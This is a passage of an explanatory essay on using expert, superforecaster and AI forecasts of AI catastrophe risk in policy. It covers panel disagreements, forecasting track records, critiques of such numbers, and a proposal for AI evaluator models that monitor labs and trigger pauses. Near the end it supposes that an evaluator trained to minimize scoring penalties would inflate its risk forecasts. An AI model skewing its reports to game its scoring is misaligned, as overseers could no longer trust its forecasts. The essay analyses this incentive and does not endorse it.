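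The panel's 0.3% estimate is hard to reconcile with the earlier study, in which experts expected the risk to reach 1.5% once AI matched the virologists. AI had passed that test before Parry and colleagues began their survey. The two panels had different members and defined an outbreak slightly differently, so their estimates don't strictly contradict each other. But people may react more strongly to a hypothetical breakthrough than to the same breakthrough once it has happened. If so, panels will exaggerate how much risk depends on any condition they are asked about, including a policy.

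### Track records

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists debated and forecast long-term dangers. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists had done about equally well. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists renewable energy, nuclear weapons and AI benchmarks among the topics covered. Both groups badly underestimated progress in AI, according to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

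Because the two groups tied on the 38 questions, their short-term accuracy gives an official no reason to prefer either side in the long-term dispute. The median AI expert in the tournament put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

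Evidence on longer forecasts is scarce. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues) scored predictions from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and which borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists in nuclear proliferation had an average Brier score of 0.034 (lower is better), compared with 0.057 for other forecasters. On borders, specialists had no advantage (0.097 against 0.092), and everyone's errors grew more quickly with time than they did on nuclear powers.

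So forecasts 25 years ahead can be better than guesses, at least for things that change slowly and have well-known warning signs. But the evidence is thin. The 1988 group had only four proliferation specialists among 13 people, and the 1997 group had 11 among 34. Participants also had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero, so we can't tell from the data whether anyone could distinguish a 0.3% risk from a 3% risk.

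Tetlock and colleagues also asked how the scores would have changed if history had gone differently. The specialists' lead would have been larger if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons by 2022, and it would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. Even a 25-year record covers only one of the ways history could have gone.

The format of a question can matter as much as who answers it. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when there would be a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task, and asked others how likely this was by certain dates. Researchers given the first format put the 50% point 17 years away, while those given the second put it 34 years away. With both formats combined, researchers expected machines to be able to do every task by 2047 but every occupation only by 2116, although an occupation is made up of tasks. An official could therefore choose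 a question that gives a timeline to suit almost any policy.

### The case against using these numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology) that governments should ignore estimates of extinction risk from AI. They say a forecaster can justify a probability with similar past events, a reliable theory, or personal judgment. Car insurers count past events, and astronomers use physics to extend the record of small asteroid impacts to large ones. Extinction from AI has no similar past events and no such theory, so forecasters have only their judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason to think that skill at predicting elections carries over to predicting extinction.

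Narayanan and Kapoor also compare two hypothetical forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of whom never reports less than 1%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion questions before the better forecaster had a 95% chance of a better Brier score. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate tiny risks a thousandfold and still have an excellent record.

The argument is sound for ordinary tournaments, but the figure of a trillion questions assumes that the two forecasters answer different ones. If they answered the same questions, about 80,000 would be enough, or about 800 if every true probability were below 1%. In the simulated cities that Lee and colleagues replayed 1,000 times, only 940 questions were enough to reveal this kind of exaggeration. Researchers can therefore find out whether a forecaster habitually overestimates small risks, though they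 still can't check an estimate of extinction risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the estimates to be too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to work on it or take up forecasting. They doubt that reciprocal scoring would help, since forecasters could stay close to the published medians from the 2022 tournament. Their final, political objection is that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and a forecaster's hunch is not such a reason.

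Defenders reply that refusing to use numbers doesn't remove the guesswork. An official who calls a risk "negligible" is also making a forecast, but one that readers will interpret differently and nobody can score. Changes in a panel's estimates can also be informative even when their level is doubtful. A commenter on the essay points out that the same objection applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is also a forecast without past cases or a theory behind it.

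Another commenter raises a problem that matters more for choosing a policy, which is that AI risk has no baseline in which nobody tries to reduce it. We can define such a baseline for asteroids, but AI companies make their models more controllable as part of making them useful. An estimate of "the risk from AI" that doesn't specify a policy therefore mixes many possible policies. Panels can avoid this by asking about two specific policies, as the COVID-19 tournament did.

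The disagreement between panels matters only for some decisions. Suppose a safeguard would remove a tenth of the extinction risk, which is 0.3 percentage points on the AI experts' median estimate and about 0.04 on the superforecasters'. If officials consider the safeguard worthwhile for a reduction of 0.01 points, they can adopt it without deciding which panel to believe. But if a pause would also remove a tenth of the risk and needed a reduction of 0.1 points to be worthwhile, it would be justified on the experts' median but not on the superforecasters'. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates, but officials need some idea of the range to identify such policies.

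### AI forecasters as advisers

AI forecasters could answer the same policy questions every day, which no human panel would do. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) judged in June that the best models were about as accurate as the median public participant in forecasting studies, but less accurate than superforecasters. That comparison was indirect because the human forecasts dated from July 2024. AI forecasters have since come close to human professionals on questions that resolve.

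Accuracy on such questions leaves open whether AI systems can forecast the effects of a policy. FutureSearch, whose example of a pause on AI training gave misleading odds of 62% and 8%, now offers what it calls decision forecasts. It says an AI system's forecast can be read as causal when four conditions hold:

- One specific person is deciding. Otherwise the forecaster starts to reason about what would make a committee or a parliament agree.
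- The decider supplies the relevant background.
- The decision is soon, so the forecaster need not guess how the world will change first.
- The decision is hard to reverse. Otherwise, "no" today may mean "yes" next month.

FutureSearch then tells the model to imagine that it is in the room advising the decision maker, and to forecast the outcome of each option as a separate hypothetical in which other people may react to the decision. Karger and colleagues, by contrast, asked forecasters to hold everything else equal at the start. Specifying which reactions count is important because a pause could have very different effects depending on whether foreign companies respond by speeding up.

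A grant that one person awards meets all four conditions. Congress passing a pause fails the first, because hundreds of people decide, and the fourth, because Congress can repeal it. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra came closer, since the company could decide soon and with full information. But it would meet the first condition only if a single executive had the final say, and it fails the fourth because the company could still release the model later. Publishing a model's weights would come closer still if one person made the decision, because nobody can recall the copies.

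FutureSearch says its method rests on practice, not theory. Its evidence that the instructions work is that the model's written reasoning looks like a good human adviser's. A stronger test would use the instructions to forecast the effects measured in randomized trials and compare the forecasts with the results.

### Letting forecasts trigger regulation

Abaluck proposes giving AI forecasters a formal role in regulation so that regulators can act before a model demonstrates a dangerous ability. A government agency or its contractor would run several "evaluator" models with read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI company. Each evaluator would forecast the probability of specific disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the company carried on as planned. If the probability passed a threshold, the regulator would halt development, which could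 resume only after the forecast risk of resuming had stayed low for a fixed period.

The forecasts would be as precise as market contracts. In one example, the condition is that OpenAI deploys a model called GPT-7 before June 2028 without enhanced biological safeguards. The outcome is that an incident kills at least a million people within the following year, and that access to GPT-7 contributed substantially to the incident. Abaluck acknowledges that these forecasts are conditional and that counterfactual forecasts would be more relevant to decisions. The conditional forecasts could show that some action is necessary without showing which action would work.

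If a regulator blocks a release because of a warning, nobody finds out whether the warning was right. Suppose the regulator blocks any release with a forecast risk of a serious incident above 10%, and evaluators forecast 15% for each of 20 releases. The regulator would block all 20, and the record would look the same whether three of them would have ended badly or none. Only forecasts below the threshold get checked, so the regulator would discover evaluators who underestimate the risk but never those who overestimate it.

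This could also distort how the evaluators learn. Suppose an evaluator's best estimate is 8%. If it reports 8%, the release goes ahead and its expected Brier penalty is about 0.07. If it reports 11%, the regulator blocks the release and there is no penalty. Training an evaluator to minimize its penalties would therefore push it towards unnecessary pauses. Companies could hide evidence, making the opposite error more likely. Abaluck would punish this with heavy fines, suspended permits and, in some cases, criminal charges.

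Abaluck's partial answer is to test the evaluators on more frequent events, such as security incidents short of a disaster and the benchmark results of unreleased models, and to compare them with superforecasters before relying on them. For minor incidents, the regulator could also allow a few randomly chosen releases above the threshold and give more weight to the scores of the forecasts for those releases. It could not responsibly do this when the forecast is of a million deaths. It could still test a blocked model in a secure laboratory and score the evaluators' forecasts of the results. That would show whether the evaluators exaggerate what the model can do, but not whether anyone would have used it to cause a disaster.
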